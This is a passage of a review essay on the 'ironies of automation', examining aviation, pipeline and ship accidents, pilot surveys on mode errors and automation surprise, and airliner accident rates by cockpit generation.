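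The case better fits Bainbridge's claim about people having to check a system that makes better decisions than they do. The leak-detection system was right, and the staff overruled it. But the line carried nearly 12 million gallons a day, and if Kuprewicz's figure is even roughly right, an operator who obeyed every alarm would have repeatedly shut it down without need. Enbridge's staff had no good answer to Bainbridge's question of whose decision should prevail when a person and a computer disagree.

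Other parts of the accident had little to do with automation. The operator on duty at the time of the rupture was actively controlling the pipeline, shutting down the pumps himself, one station after another. A poor handover can happen in any workplace. Canada's National Energy Board found that Enbridge had not followed its own approved procedures.

### The crash near Cali

In the mid-1990s a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when a controller cleared it "to Cali". By Strauch's account, the captain took this to mean "direct to Cali" and reprogrammed the flight management system to head straight for the beacon where the approach began. As designed, the system then deleted the waypoints (named positions on the route) between the aircraft and the beacon. When the controller asked the crew to report passing one of these waypoints, neither pilot could find it. They searched repeatedly,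 then manually turned the aircraft back towards Cali and hit a mountain, killing nearly everyone on board.

Bainbridge's claim about the missing overview fits the Cali accident best. Strauch points out that pilots of earlier aircraft had to work out their flight path from charts, airspeed, position and wind. Pilots of the 757 could read it from the displays. Bainbridge had wondered whether a display could supply an overview or whether people had to build one by working on the task. The Cali crew had an excellent display and still lost track of where they were, which favours the view that people have to build the overview themselves.

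The pilots were busy, though, rather than passively monitoring, and much of their work was with the flight management system. Strauch sees a further irony in this, since they were using the automation to solve a problem that their use of it had helped to cause. He thinks it possible, "if not likely", that a crew with less automation would have caught the error. But he doesn't compare them with such a crew, and pilots flew into mountains long before flight management systems existed.

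### Three landings at the wrong speed

An autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the speed the pilots have selected. Strauch describes three accidents over about 30 years in which the pilots relied on the autothrottle to control their approach speed and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong.

| Accident | Selected speed | Actual speed | Autothrottle | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, February 1984 (DC-10) | 155 knots | about 185 knots | Malfunctioned | 0 |
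| Amsterdam, February 2009 (Boeing 737) | 144 knots | 107 knots | Malfunctioned | 9 |
| San Francisco, July 2013 (Boeing 777) | 132 knots | about 112 knots | Had stopped controlling speed | 3 |

The New York aircraft landed too fast and ran off the runway. The other two flew too slowly and crashed before landing. At San Francisco, nothing had broken. One of the pilots had reduced thrust by hand, and the autothrottle responded by changing to a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. The only sign of the change was a small visual cue. According to Strauch, neither the pilots nor their airline knew that this could happen.

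These are his clearest examples of failed monitoring, because the instruments showed the speed correctly each time. They don't support Bainbridge's explanation that attention fades during long, uneventful watching, because the last few minutes before landing are busy. At San Francisco, the pilots were concentrating on their flight path and neglected the speed because they thought something else was controlling it. Her conclusion about monitoring still holds, but the cause here was misplaced trust.

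An earlier accident in Strauch's article fits the 1983 paper more closely than any of these. A Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco, when one of its four engines lost power. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections. When it could correct no further, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea.

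Strauch treats this as a failure of monitoring after hours of automatic flight, and the investigators did fault the captain for not watching the instruments. But it also closely matches Bainbridge's hidden failure, because the autopilot masked the growing problem, as the automatic valve did on the leaking tank. Strauch's summary of her paper omits hidden failure, and he does not mention this match, although it is one of the best in his evidence.

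### Are the new ironies new?

Strauch believes several more ironies have emerged since 1983. One is that automation can hide an operator's lack of skill. His example is the captain of a Jetstream 41, a small turboprop airliner that crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed his flight tests for first officer and, later, for captain, passing each on the second attempt. At another airline, only about 2 percent of pilots failed such tests. He usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches, but on this aircraft the pilot had to control the speed by hand. He had managed this in clear weather over the previous three months. In snow, with nothing to see outside, he let the speed fall too low to keep the aircraft flying.

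This irony is the most likely to be new, because Bainbridge described automation that hides a fault in the process, while here it hid a fault in the operator. But good weather had also helped hide that fault, and anyone who read the captain's training record would have seen two failed tests.

Another is that automation can magnify small errors, as it did with the misheard clearance at Cali. Strauch's second example is an Airbus A310 that hit a mountain near Kathmandu in 1992, after its crew flew past a waypoint while using the automation to look for it. Wiener made the same point in 1989, warning of fewer but more critical errors.

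Strauch also finds it ironic that pilots could repeat the same airspeed error after investigators had published a full account of it. There are closer repetitions in pipeline and ship accidents. In March 1991, staff in the same Edmonton control centre misread a rupture as column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB as saying that Enbridge responded with a 10-minute limit. But in 2010 its staff pumped oil into the broken line for an hour and a half.

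The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts in 1995, about 17 miles from its intended track. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose, and the officers had not noticed that the receiver was estimating the ship's position instead of measuring it. The NTSB asked the US Coast Guard to press for international training standards for officers who used such navigation systems. The Coast Guard refused because it considered the existing standards good enough. The Crown Princess accident happened eight years after that refusal. Bainbridge did not discuss how organisations respond to investigations, so in that sense the point is new. But the causes were a broken rule and a rejected recommendation, and both are also found in industries with hardly any automation.

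Strauch's other two additions amount to one argument, that designers provide more functions than operators need or than training can cover, so operators can qualify without mastering their equipment. On the Crown Princess, for example, the navigation system came with a 293-page manual, three steering modes, ten levels for the weather setting and 35 different trackpilot alarms. All three officers had taken the manufacturer's three- or four-day course, the captain nine years earlier. Many such courses did not require students to show at the end that they could use the system. Strauch adds that the captain was trying to learn about the system from the staff captain, who knew less than he thought he did.

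The number of functions has grown since 1983. Bainbridge complained that designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, and Strauch similarly objects to designers adding whatever the technology allows and leaving the operator to learn it. Bainbridge had also explained why classroom knowledge fades unless people use it. Deborah Hersman, a member of the NTSB's board, made a similar point when she voted against a recommendation for compulsory training. She argued that this crew had already had the training, so a rule would not prevent another accident unless it also required crews to show competence and maintain it. Strauch recommends giving operators only the functions they need and making designers show that any others improve performance.

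### Why Strauch expects the ironies to last

Strauch argues that, whatever engineers achieve, the ironies will persist as long as people have to stand by for failures. He reasons that nobody can guarantee an automatic system is free of faults, so regulators, companies and the public will insist on having people ready to step in. Those people will lack practice, have trouble following what the system is doing, and make mistakes of their own. However, he thinks better design and training can reduce the harm, and he accepts that accidents have become rarer.

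The argument is strongest for an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop while someone works out what is wrong, and weaker for a system that can. At Marshall, the pumping station shut itself down when the pipe burst, and the line stood idle for ten hours. Most of the oil escaped because people restarted it. If the leak alarm had locked the pumps until someone inspected the line, about 160,000 gallons would have been lost instead of 843,000. The many false alarms would have made such a lock expensive, but costs can change and leak detection can improve.

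Bainbridge suggested that operators who monitor automation also take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Strauch reports that the airline in the San Francisco accident instead required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. He attributes much of the trouble with training to its cost, since training brings in no revenue. This is evidence that companies have not adopted Bainbridge's remedies, as Baxter and Cartlidge also believed, but it does not show that the remedies would fail if companies did adopt them.

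### Arguing from accidents

A few well-documented accidents are enough to disprove the claim that modern equipment has abolished the ironies, and to that extent both reviews succeed. Such cases cannot show how often the problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on published or reported cases makes it difficult to say how widespread the problems are. Strauch makes no such reservation about his cases, and suggests that the importance of Bainbridge's paper may even have increased.

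The main difficulty is that accident reports leave out the takeovers that went well. Suppose operators take over 1,000 times, ten takeovers end in accidents, and investigators find that the operator lacked an overview in all ten. The accident reports would be identical whether operators also lacked an overview in 500 of the successful takeovers or in only ten. But in the first case, people without an overview coped 98 percent of the time, while in the second they failed half the time.

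A second weakness is that Strauch matched the accidents to Bainbridge's claims after they had happened. Her claims cover operators who have lost their skills or don't know the state of the system, alarms that nobody heeds, and faults that nobody can see. Almost any accident involving automation would fit at least one of them. The Crown Princess accident seems to fit two until one considers the second officer's history, and the Marshall accident fits a different claim from the one Strauch chose. A stricter test would require specifying in advance what kind of accident would count against her claims.

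Besides accidents, Strauch cites experiments in driving simulators. In one, by Strand and colleagues, drivers took longer to brake for a car in front the more of the driving was automated. Unlike accident reports, such experiments can compare people with more and less automation, but a driving simulator is very different from a ship's bridge.

The NTSB came closer to a fair sample when it collected 13 accidents and incidents on large cruise ships with integrated navigation systems. Five were technical faults with no crew error. Most of the information came from the cruise lines, which had no duty to report minor events. The collection still has no record of the times when an officer switched off the autopilot, took the wheel and steadied the ship.

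## The view that poor feedback is at fault, and the evidence from glass cockpits

Donald Norman also discusses the Boeing 747 whose autopilot masked a failing engine in his well-known 1990 paper, but he draws a different conclusion from Strauch's. Norman, then at the University of California, San Diego, prepared the paper for a Royal Society meeting in June 1989. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepts that automation contributes to accidents but denies that there is too much of it. He argues that automatic equipment works well in normal conditions but gives people too little feedback about what it is doing, so they are unprepared when it reaches its limits.

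### The silent autopilot

Norman's clearest example comes from a report that a captain filed with NASA's voluntary incident reporting scheme in February 1987. Soon after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel streaming from the wing had put the load about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been keeping the aircraft level by turning the wheel.

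The wheel had moved in front of both pilots, so they technically had the information, but neither noticed until the second officer mentioned the fuel. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer there also missed the wheel's position, although he had read the report of the original incident.

Norman then asks readers to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A first officer who had to keep increasing the correction would probably say so and wonder aloud why. The captain would know of the problem long before it became dangerous, even if neither understood it.

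Norman also describes a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, because the captain was incapacitated and perhaps dead. The first officer had not realised, since this captain rarely answered his callouts anyway. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman concludes that silence is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying. But the crash also weakens his thought experiment, which assumes a first officer who talks and so compares the autopilot with a well-trained crew.

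The fuel leak works like Bainbridge's leaking tank. Bainbridge treated this kind of hidden failure as one problem among several and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Norman considers it the central problem and wants people to know about the growing correction well before anything fails. The difference matters in the 747 case because the autopilot sounded an alert when it disconnected, but by then the crew had no time to find the cause. Bainbridge's proposal for equipment that monitors the process for unusual movements would have come closer to what Norman wanted.

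### Less intelligent or more

Norman argues that automatic equipment is silent because it can work without reporting anything. A designer building a device to keep an aircraft level has finished once it does so. Feedback matters only because equipment fails and unexpected things happen, which are also the reasons for having a pilot.

He describes the automation of his day as having intermediate intelligence. It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not deal with every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. He therefore wanted automation to be either less or more intelligent. With less automation, people would make the corrections themselves and notice when they had to make more of them. More intelligent equipment would detect that it was compensating more than usual and report this without becoming a nuisance.

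Norman acknowledged in 1989 that the more intelligent version would be hard to build. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for a turning control wheel or for fuel leaving the wrong tank, but the next fault would involve some other system. A general solution would need equipment that could work out the implications of its own settings, which nobody knew how to build. He did not think more alarms would help either, because an alarm that sounds whenever a single reading crosses a threshold is often wrong.

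### What surprised pilots

The diagnosis predicts that pilots of glass cockpits will often be unsure what their equipment is doing, even when nothing has broken. Earl Wiener had begun collecting evidence on this before Norman wrote. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported a three-year NASA study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight.

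Wiener's questionnaire asked pilots how far they agreed with 36 statements. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener wrote that pilots in glass cockpits most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a short summary of the work, he added that the equipment was highly reliable and that workload might go up or down. He also found that pilots spent less time looking outside near airports, and recommended displays that make errors evident.

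These answers did not show what the surprises were. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, set out to learn this in a series of studies published in journals between 1992 and 1995. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a NASA report, brings the papers together. They began by surveying 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. About two-thirds of these said the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent said there were modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand.

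The last figure is more than double Wiener's, probably in part because his covered only pilots with at least a year on the aircraft. In the new survey, 54 percent of the 104 pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit before said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had. However, only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more willing to reply. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence than the incidents the pilots described.

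Many of those incidents involved vertical navigation, in which the flight management system calculates and flies the climb and descent. In one, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so, but left 31,000 feet in the computer as their cruising altitude. The aircraft stayed level when it should have started its descent. By the time the pilots worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the calculated path, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

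Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. For example, if a pilot selected too steep a climb for the aircraft to keep its speed, the system switched to a mode that protected the speed, and the rate of climb could change dramatically. These reports fit Norman's diagnosis well. It only partly fits another 54 reports, in which the computer had rejected an entry, usually because the airline was using three versions of the software that expected different formats. Better error messages would have helped, but using a single version would have prevented the problem.

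Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 training sessions for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned the basic operations, but in the later sessions their mistakes and questions came from not knowing how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle did in a normal takeoff but be unable to apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

Pilots still reported being surprised by the automation after glass cockpits were no longer new. In late 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, using 15 of Wiener's statements with slight changes. They distributed 2,909 questionnaires and could use 562 of the replies. The typical pilot had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft as Wiener's typical pilot. The pilots tended to agree that the automation surprised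 them, with an average of 3.37 on a scale where 3 was neutral and 5 was strong agreement. Wiener's pilots had agreed only slightly more.

Within this group, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand. Hutchins and colleagues also found a pattern of answers from pilots who thought the automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft but did not understand its modes. They called this pattern "automation as magic"; some pilots had used the word "magic" in interviews.

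### Twenty pilots in a trainer

Questionnaires can only uncover gaps that pilots know they have. To find the others, Sarter and Woods built a series of problems into a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a 737-300 training simulator. Of the twenty pilots who took part, fourteen had flown glass cockpits for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training for the aircraft. Each flew with an instructor who played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer recorded what the pilots did, and the pilots answered questions at quiet moments.

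Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Rarer situations were much harder for them.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | Unless disconnected, the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting it |
| Normal takeoff | Which two autothrottle indications will appear on the display | 5 of 20 named both |
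| Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | Which three methods work | 3 of 20 knew all three; 7 knew none |
| Losing the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the descent | How the aircraft will behave without it | About half could explain it |

The abandoned takeoff test shows that most of the group did not know what the equipment would do next. It does not show that 80 percent of the pilots would have mishandled a real takeoff, because they only had to say what they would do. Three of the 16 realised that they had left something out when the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly. Another two were unsure, but said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case, which might have worked.

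The lost glideslope supports Norman's view most directly. The display signalled the loss by removing the glideslope indicator and the bars that guide the pilot. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time them precisely, but the cue was plainly a poor one, because people are bad at noticing that something has disappeared.

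The other results point to gaps in knowledge as much as to poor displays. Sarter and Woods think that the two problems make each other worse. Pilots who don't understand the modes cannot interpret the indications, and with little feedback they cannot learn from experience that their understanding is wrong. After the flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can also avoid the difficult parts of the system for years by using a few familiar methods.

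Practice improved some things. Five of the six trainees, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, and forgot to activate a mode that would make the aircraft act on it. But experienced pilots did markedly better on only three of the scenario's tasks, though the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

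### A mode error, step by step

A mode error is an action that would suit one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Researchers first studied these errors in simple devices such as word processors, where the user can usually see the mistake at once. In an aircraft, the effect may take much longer to become obvious.

Sarter and Woods use the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India, in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the selected speed by adjusting the nose. The aircraft then descends as steeply as it must to keep that speed, and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. Their reconstruction runs as follows:

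1. **Pilot input.** The pilot selected a lower altitude. At that moment the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude that the crew had selected earlier.
2. **Mode change.** Within those 200 feet, the system was in a phase called "altitude acquisition". Selecting a lower altitude during this phase also activated open descent.
3. **Display cue.** The mode indication changed. The pilot had no reason to expect this, so he may not have been watching for it.
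4. **Aircraft response.** The engines went to idle, and the aircraft descended too fast to reach the runway. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods had to infer what the pilot knew and where he was looking. If they are right, this could have happened without him being generally inattentive. Pilots look at the mode indications when they expect a change, not throughout a flight, and this change came from an action that would not have caused it at another moment.

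They also describe a cockpit in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display. An angle of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same on it as a vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is only about 620 feet a minute. A pilot who meant to enter the angle but had the display in vertical-speed mode would descend four times as fast as intended.

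An automation surprise is a broader category, since it need not involve a mistake by the pilot. A system that abandons a selected rate of climb to protect the aircraft's speed is working as designed and may be preventing an accident, but it still surprises a pilot who did not know it would do so.

### Automation as a team member

Woods, Sarter and Charles Billings thought that better displays would be only part of the answer. Woods and Sarter (1998) wanted to make automation "more of a team player", meaning that pilots should be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and redirect it easily. In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), Billings, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, turned similar ideas into principles for designing aircraft and air traffic systems.

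In a book the following year, Billings traced the main problems to complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. The 737-300 survey has examples of each. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude (complexity), and an altitude selected on one panel could prevent a descent that the crew had programmed on another (coupling). The system could change modes without a command (autonomy), and some of its current targets appeared only on computer pages that the pilot had to call up (opacity).

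Norman's paper is mostly about the information people get from the machine. The team-member view also covers the instructions they can give it, and the simulator study shows why this matters. The seven pilots who knew no way to leave the approach mode would have gained little from a display that showed the mode more clearly, because they needed to know which control would get them out of it.

Sarter and Woods suggested reducing the number of modes, using sound or touch to signal changes, and showing what the automation had done and would do next. They were more doubtful about "management by consent", under which the whole team, human and machine, would have to agree to every input. This would keep everyone informed but add to the work that automation was supposed to reduce. They also saw problems with equipment that blocks mistaken inputs. To recognise a mistake, it would have to infer what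 the pilot meant to do, and a wrong inference would make it interrupt at the wrong moments.

Comparing automation to a colleague can itself mislead. Sarter and Woods thought that pilots who entered a new target without activating a mode were treating the computer like a human crew member, who would understand that the captain wanted the aircraft to go there. Automation that seems cooperative but needs exact instructions may cause more of these errors.

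Woods also did not think that better teamwork would make expertise less necessary. In AIN's *Cockpit Automation Still Very Much a Work in Progress* (2008), he calls it a myth that companies can invest less in human expertise as they invest more in automation, and says that automation creates new requirements for knowledge and skill. This is close to Bainbridge's claim that the most reliable systems may need the most training, though her reason was that operators get so little practice.

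### What US regulators found

In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot tried to overcome the autopilot by force. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, this accident finally led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a review of how crews work with modern flight decks. Woods was one of its technical advisers.

The review's 1996 report found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved. Pilots also disagreed about which modes suited which phases of flight, and about whether to use automation or switch it off in unusual situations. According to Learmount, the report severely criticised training and the lack of regulatory standards for cockpit design. Kathy Abbott of NASA, who co-chaired the team, said most pilots reported learning to use the automation on the job and needing about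 a year of airline flying to become competent.

Airlines and regulators responded mainly with policies, procedures and training, according to AeroSafety World (2008). Meanwhile, the number of modes had grown. Boeing researchers put it at about 25 on a typical airliner in a 2004 report quoted by the magazine. Their research indicated that 30 to 40 percent of mode changes went undetected, even though the display briefly drew a green box around each new mode.

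In 2013 a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, which updated the 1996 review. The group drew on accidents, incidents and observations of ordinary flights, and found that pilots still commonly had trouble selecting and understanding modes and still made errors in programming the flight management system. The main change was that the group looked beyond the interface between crew and equipment, the focus of the 1996 review, to how pilots control the aircraft's path by any means, including by hand. It reported weaknesses in manual flying as well, but credited pilots with routinely dealing with problems before they became accidents.

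Some writers think the transition to glass cockpits caused most of the difficulty. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, says that glass cockpits changed the pilot's job from controlling the aircraft to managing systems that controlled it, and that "everything went right" once people understood this. He is probably right that the new role caused some of the early trouble. But his claim that everything then went right is hard to reconcile with Boeing's figures or with the 2013 findings, which came a generation after the first glass cockpits.

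The evidence for aircraft flying today is weaker. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an undated news article that was online in August 2026, reports a survey of 145 airline pilots by the researcher Joris Field. The pilots experienced an average of two mode confusion events a year each. If they flew about 530 hours a year, as the pilots in Hutchins and colleagues' survey did on the 757 and 767, that would be one event every 265 hours. Vertical navigation caused the most confusion, as it had for many of the pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed. A single survey cannot show whether the problem is growing or shrinking, and pilots can report only the confusion they noticed.

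### New errors, or the missing overview again?

The operators Bainbridge described lacked an overview of the process because they had not been controlling it. Pilots who ask what the automation will do next seem to lack an overview too. One could therefore treat mode errors and automation surprises as modern cases of the same problem.

That explains some of these cases. The crew who stayed at 29,000 feet had lost track of how a controller's instruction affected their earlier plan. A crew working out the descent itself would have had to take the new altitude into account. Similarly, the captain who did not know that the autopilot was correcting for a fuel leak would have had to make the correction himself if he had been flying by hand.

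The Bangalore pilot's error is harder to explain this way. He was giving the aircraft instructions, not watching passively, and no equipment had failed. He could have known his exact height, speed and distance from the runway without knowing that selecting a lower altitude would idle the engines. For that he needed to know a rule about the automation and remember that it applied within 200 feet of the selected altitude. Pilots can also lose track of where they are without making a mode error, as they could long before aircraft had flight management systems.

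Sarter and Woods also found that pilots had trouble more often when moving between levels of automation than when changing from automatic to manual control. Discussions of automation often concentrate on the change to manual control, the moment that most concerned Bainbridge. When moving between levels, pilots had to keep track of several modes and targets at once, so they had to follow the automation as well as the flight. These moves tend to come during busy climbs and descents.

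Bainbridge anticipated part of this when she warned that people need to know which tasks a computer is handling. Her point about unused knowledge also applies to the pilots who could describe the autothrottle but could not use what they knew during an aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge "inert".

*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used a field survey of aviation to compare two accounts of automation surprise. One treats a surprise as a failure of an individual's thinking, measured against what he or she should have known. The other treats it as part of how people and equipment together make sense of a situation. The survey data fitted the second account well. That account is closer to the team-member view, and it suggests that urging pilots to pay more attention is a poor remedy.

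Automation surprise therefore covers more than one kind of problem. Many surprises result from the missing overview, now in a new setting. Mode error is a separate problem. Its general form was already familiar from other computers, but it is not among the eight claims of the 1983 paper, because it arises while a person is actively directing equipment that works as designed.

### What feedback cannot supply

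Better feedback may not be enough to prevent surprises, even if poor feedback causes many of them, because pilots have to notice it. Boeing's green box was meant to draw attention to mode changes, but pilots missed about a third of them. At San Francisco in 2013, the pilots also missed a change in autothrottle mode that the display showed. Norman could reply that these were poor cues. He wanted feedback more like a colleague's remarks, and the simulator work suggests that pilots attend best to indications they expect. But he also admitted that the attempts of his day irritated people as much as they informed them.

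Some people in the industry doubted that pilots could stay aware of a flight through information alone. FlightGlobal quotes a remark from 1994, after more than a decade of glass cockpits, that pilots "have to be able to act in order to maintain awareness". The speaker suggested that pilots' workload might have become too low. Bainbridge left open the possibility that people can form an overview only by working on the task. If so, a clearer display will help a pilot who is already involved more than one who has been watching for three hours.

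A display cannot keep a skill in practice either. *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Guidelines* (2021) reprints an early list of questions for designers by a researcher named Edwards. One question is what happens to manual skill when pilots practise it only occasionally, especially those who never had long experience of older equipment. Sarter and Woods did not try to answer this. They tested pilots' understanding of modes, and their simulator did not allow hand flying below 1,000 feet. Their studies are good evidence that pilots misunderstood the automation, but they give no reason to think that skill loss matters less than Norman's argument implies.

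Norman's remedy can make a takeover easier by prompting it earlier. Suppose the captain with the leaking tank had received a warning when the aircraft was 500 pounds out of balance instead of 2,000. The aircraft would have been easier to hold level, and the crew would have had more time to find the leak. But the pilot would still have had to fly it by hand, perhaps for the first time in weeks.

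## The view that the danger is contained or overstated

A pilot who is out of practice is less of a danger if pilots rarely have to take over from the automation and usually do so successfully. Two arguments support this less worried view of the ironies. The first is that airliners have become much safer during the same decades in which manufacturers automated more of the flying. The second is that experimenters disagree about whether people cope worse with a failure when a machine has been doing more of the work.

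### Accident rates by generation

Airbus and Boeing both publish yearly accident statistics for commercial jets. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides the aircraft into four generations by cockpit and control equipment. The table gives ten-year averages because one crash can greatly change a single year's figure. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

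| Generation | Main equipment | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (from 1952) | Dials, early autopilots | about 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Second (from 1964) | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | about 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Third (from 1980) | Glass cockpits, flight management systems | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
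| Fourth (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire controls | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore provide flight envelope protection, which limits any input that would take the aircraft outside its safe range, for example by stalling it.

The fatal accident rate of the fourth generation is about 98 percent lower than that of the first, but the two figures come from different eras. Airbus calculates a rate only for years in which a generation makes more than a million flights, so the first-generation figure reflects the airports, weather forecasts and air traffic control of the 1970s. It is fairer to compare the third and fourth generations, which flew during the same ten years. The fourth had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight.

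Even that comparison is partly between old aircraft and new ones. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives their ages as 20, 32 and 34 years. The youngest collided with an army helicopter. The other two were freighters. One veered off the runway and hit a ground vehicle, and the other lost an engine from its wing during takeoff. Age also distorts the hull-loss figures because an old aircraft is worth less, so damage that an airline would have repaired when the aircraft was newer may count as a hull loss.

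Airbus also made two decisions that slightly favour the newest aircraft. It put the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes within the decade, in the third generation. It also left out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a fourth-generation aircraft, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Third-generation aircraft made 14.3 million flights in 2025. If they made about that many every year, a rate of 0.14 per million flights means roughly 20 fatal accidents in ten years, only two of them involving the MAX. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, so one more accident in ten years would raise their rate by 0.01 at most.

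Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Boeing reports rates by aircraft type, not by generation, so its figures cannot confirm the comparison directly, though they do confirm the trend. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent and the rate of all accidents by 35 percent, while departures rose by 22 percent.

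The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, recorded 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Boeing counted 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures, or about 1.1 per million. The figures for fatal accidents differ more. IATA counted eight, about 0.21 per million flights, while Airbus's rate was 0.09. IATA included the Air India crash, and its larger number of flights suggests that it covers more kinds of aircraft. The deaths it recorded rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, mostly because of the Air India crash and the helicopter collision. All three organisations agree that accidents are very rare, but only Airbus's figures show how the rate differs between generations.

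### What made flying safer

Strauch thinks the ironies are unresolved but accepts that accidents have become rarer. When Bainbridge's paper came out, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet was the San Francisco crash of 2013. Strauch thinks this is more likely to be a real improvement than a run of luck. He attributes it partly to more reliable hardware and software, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training. Airlines also now analyse data from ordinary flights, so they can detect problems, such as aircraft descending too fast into a particular airport, before they cause a crash.

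Strauch credits aviation's improved safety partly to research on automation, including the work that Bainbridge inspired. Designers and trainers now know more about how pilots lose track of which mode the automation is in, or defer to a computer against their own judgement. If he is right, aviation is safer partly because people acted on warnings like hers, so its safety record is poor evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

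Airbus, too, credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as equipment. Crew resource management, which trains pilots to communicate and share work, became standard in the 1980s, as glass cockpits were arriving. Airlines later adopted formal systems for finding and managing risks. This happened while the fleet was changing, so falling accident rates alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

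Engines illustrate the difficulty. Airbus attributes only 5 percent of fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025 to failures of systems or components, a category that includes engines. Such failures now rarely kill anyone, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the earlier improvement came from engines failing less often, which would have made flying safer even if cockpits had stayed the same.

The evidence is better for two kinds of accident. One is controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, water or an obstacle. Airbus finds that the rate of these fatal accidents was 87 percent lower for third-generation jets than for second-generation ones. It credits navigation displays, flight management systems and terrain warning systems, which alert pilots when they are flying towards high ground. Over the last 20 years, the rate for all jets fell by 94 percent, while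 the share of flights with both flight management and terrain warning systems rose from 68 to 99 percent.

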